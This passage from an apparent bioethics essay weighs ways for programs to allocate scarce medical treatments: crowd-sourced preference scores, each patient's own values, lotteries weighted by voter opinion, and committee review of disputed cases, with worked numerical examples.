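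The researchers first asked a group of people which characteristics ought to count. They then showed 289 others eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy apart from their kidneys or had skin cancer in remission. Each participant chose between every possible pair, 28 in all. The researchers gave each type of patient a score (s) that best fitted these choices, using the formula

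chance that people choose type 1 over type 2 = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

If one type scored 3 and another scored 1, people would choose the higher-scoring type 75 per cent of the time. The program used the scores only to break ties, so the public's preferences never reduced the number of transplants in a round.

Later research by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues raised doubts about how stable such choices are. They asked people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and answers on controversial cases changed about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Random changes partly cancel out in a large group, but they also make preferences look weaker. If people really favour one type of patient by three to one, and each answer has a 15 per cent chance of being reversed, that type would win 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference of about two to one. The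 order stays the same, so this would hardly affect a program that only breaks ties, but a hospital that weighed the scores against chances of survival would get the trade-off wrong.

Some people may also change their answers because they have no settled view. Stable answers can still be unfair. Boerstler's scenarios included patients' weight and the number of serious crimes they had committed, and a program trained on such answers could learn to give patients lower priority for either. Somebody has to decide which characteristics are eligible before anyone votes, because the vote can't settle which reasons are relevant.

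### Using each patient's own values

A third option is to let each patient set the weights. In 2019 the ethicist Rosalind McDougall criticised IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments to maximise survival. A patient might prefer ten good months at home to fourteen difficult ones in and out of hospital, but the program would rank the longer survival first. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu call this worry "machine paternalism" in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, because a program needs fixed values and those may differ from the patient's. McDougall proposed designing programs that adapt to what each patient cares about.

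This works for a patient's own treatment because she gets both the extra months and the side effects. If she changes her mind, nobody else loses anything. Her doctor should still check the program's estimate of her values more than once, since Boerstler's participants often gave a different answer on another day.

Following each patient's own values fails when patients compete. In the two-dose case, treating patient A saves more years, and treating B and C saves more lives. If A thinks years should count, while B and C think lives should, each side's values favor giving that side the drug. The program can't follow both sets of values. If it averages them, someone still has to decide how much each patient's view should count.

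Asking patients how much they value their own lives would be worse. Everyone would have a reason to give the highest answer, so the beds would go to patients who exaggerated ahead of those who were modest, honest or depressed. A patient can properly use her own values to decide whether she wants intensive care at all, but if Webster and Suarez both want the bed, the hospital needs a rule that neither of them sets.

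### Should the same case always get the same answer?

Once a hospital has chosen a rule, a program will normally apply it every time, even if the public was closely divided about it. Dickerson and colleagues worry that always giving one answer hides reasonable disagreement and makes decisions harder to contest. Suppose 60 per cent of people would count years and 40 per cent would count lives. A program that follows the majority will always treat A, and patients like B and C will never get the drug.

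A hospital could reflect the voters' disagreement by giving A's side a 60 per cent chance in a draw. A would then have a 0.48 chance of survival, and B and C would have 0.20 each. On average, the draw would save 0.88 lives and 28 years. But its odds would come from the voters' opinions, whereas Timmermann's lottery gives weight to each patient in need. If support for A rose to 90 per cent, B's and C's chances would shrink even though their illness had not changed. The draw may be defensible as a compromise between voters, but it is hard to argue that it gives B and C what they are owed.

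Battisti and Mannelli require hospitals to treat like cases alike, but a draw could give two identical patients different results. The hospital would still have treated them alike in one sense if both had the same odds. It should announce the odds beforehand, use a proper random number generator, and keep a record that others can check. Dickerson and colleagues cite research in which language models failed to randomise even in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

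Another option is for the program to refer disputed cases to a committee. It could identify them by applying every rule the hospital considers defensible and checking whether the results differ. Suppose the hospital thinks each life saved should earn a bonus of between 50 and 300 years. With a bonus of 50, A scores 40 + 0.8 × 50 = 80 and B and C score 10 + 1.0 × 50 = 60, so A comes first. With a bonus of 300, A scores 280 and B and C score 310, so they come first. The program would refer this case because the result depends on the bonus. If A's chance of survival were 0.95 instead of 0.8, A would come first at both ends of the range, and the program could allocate the drug without the committee.

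A committee takes time to meet, and its members might decide two similar cases differently. It could reduce both problems by ruling on types of case in advance, publishing its reasons, and following them in later cases unless someone showed a relevant difference. This would fit Daniels's view that a society has to work out its reasons over time, as it faces real cases. Suarez's surgeon could then look up an earlier ruling on two patients with equal prospects and argue, before Webster's operation began, that a year of undiagnosed pain makes his patient's case different.
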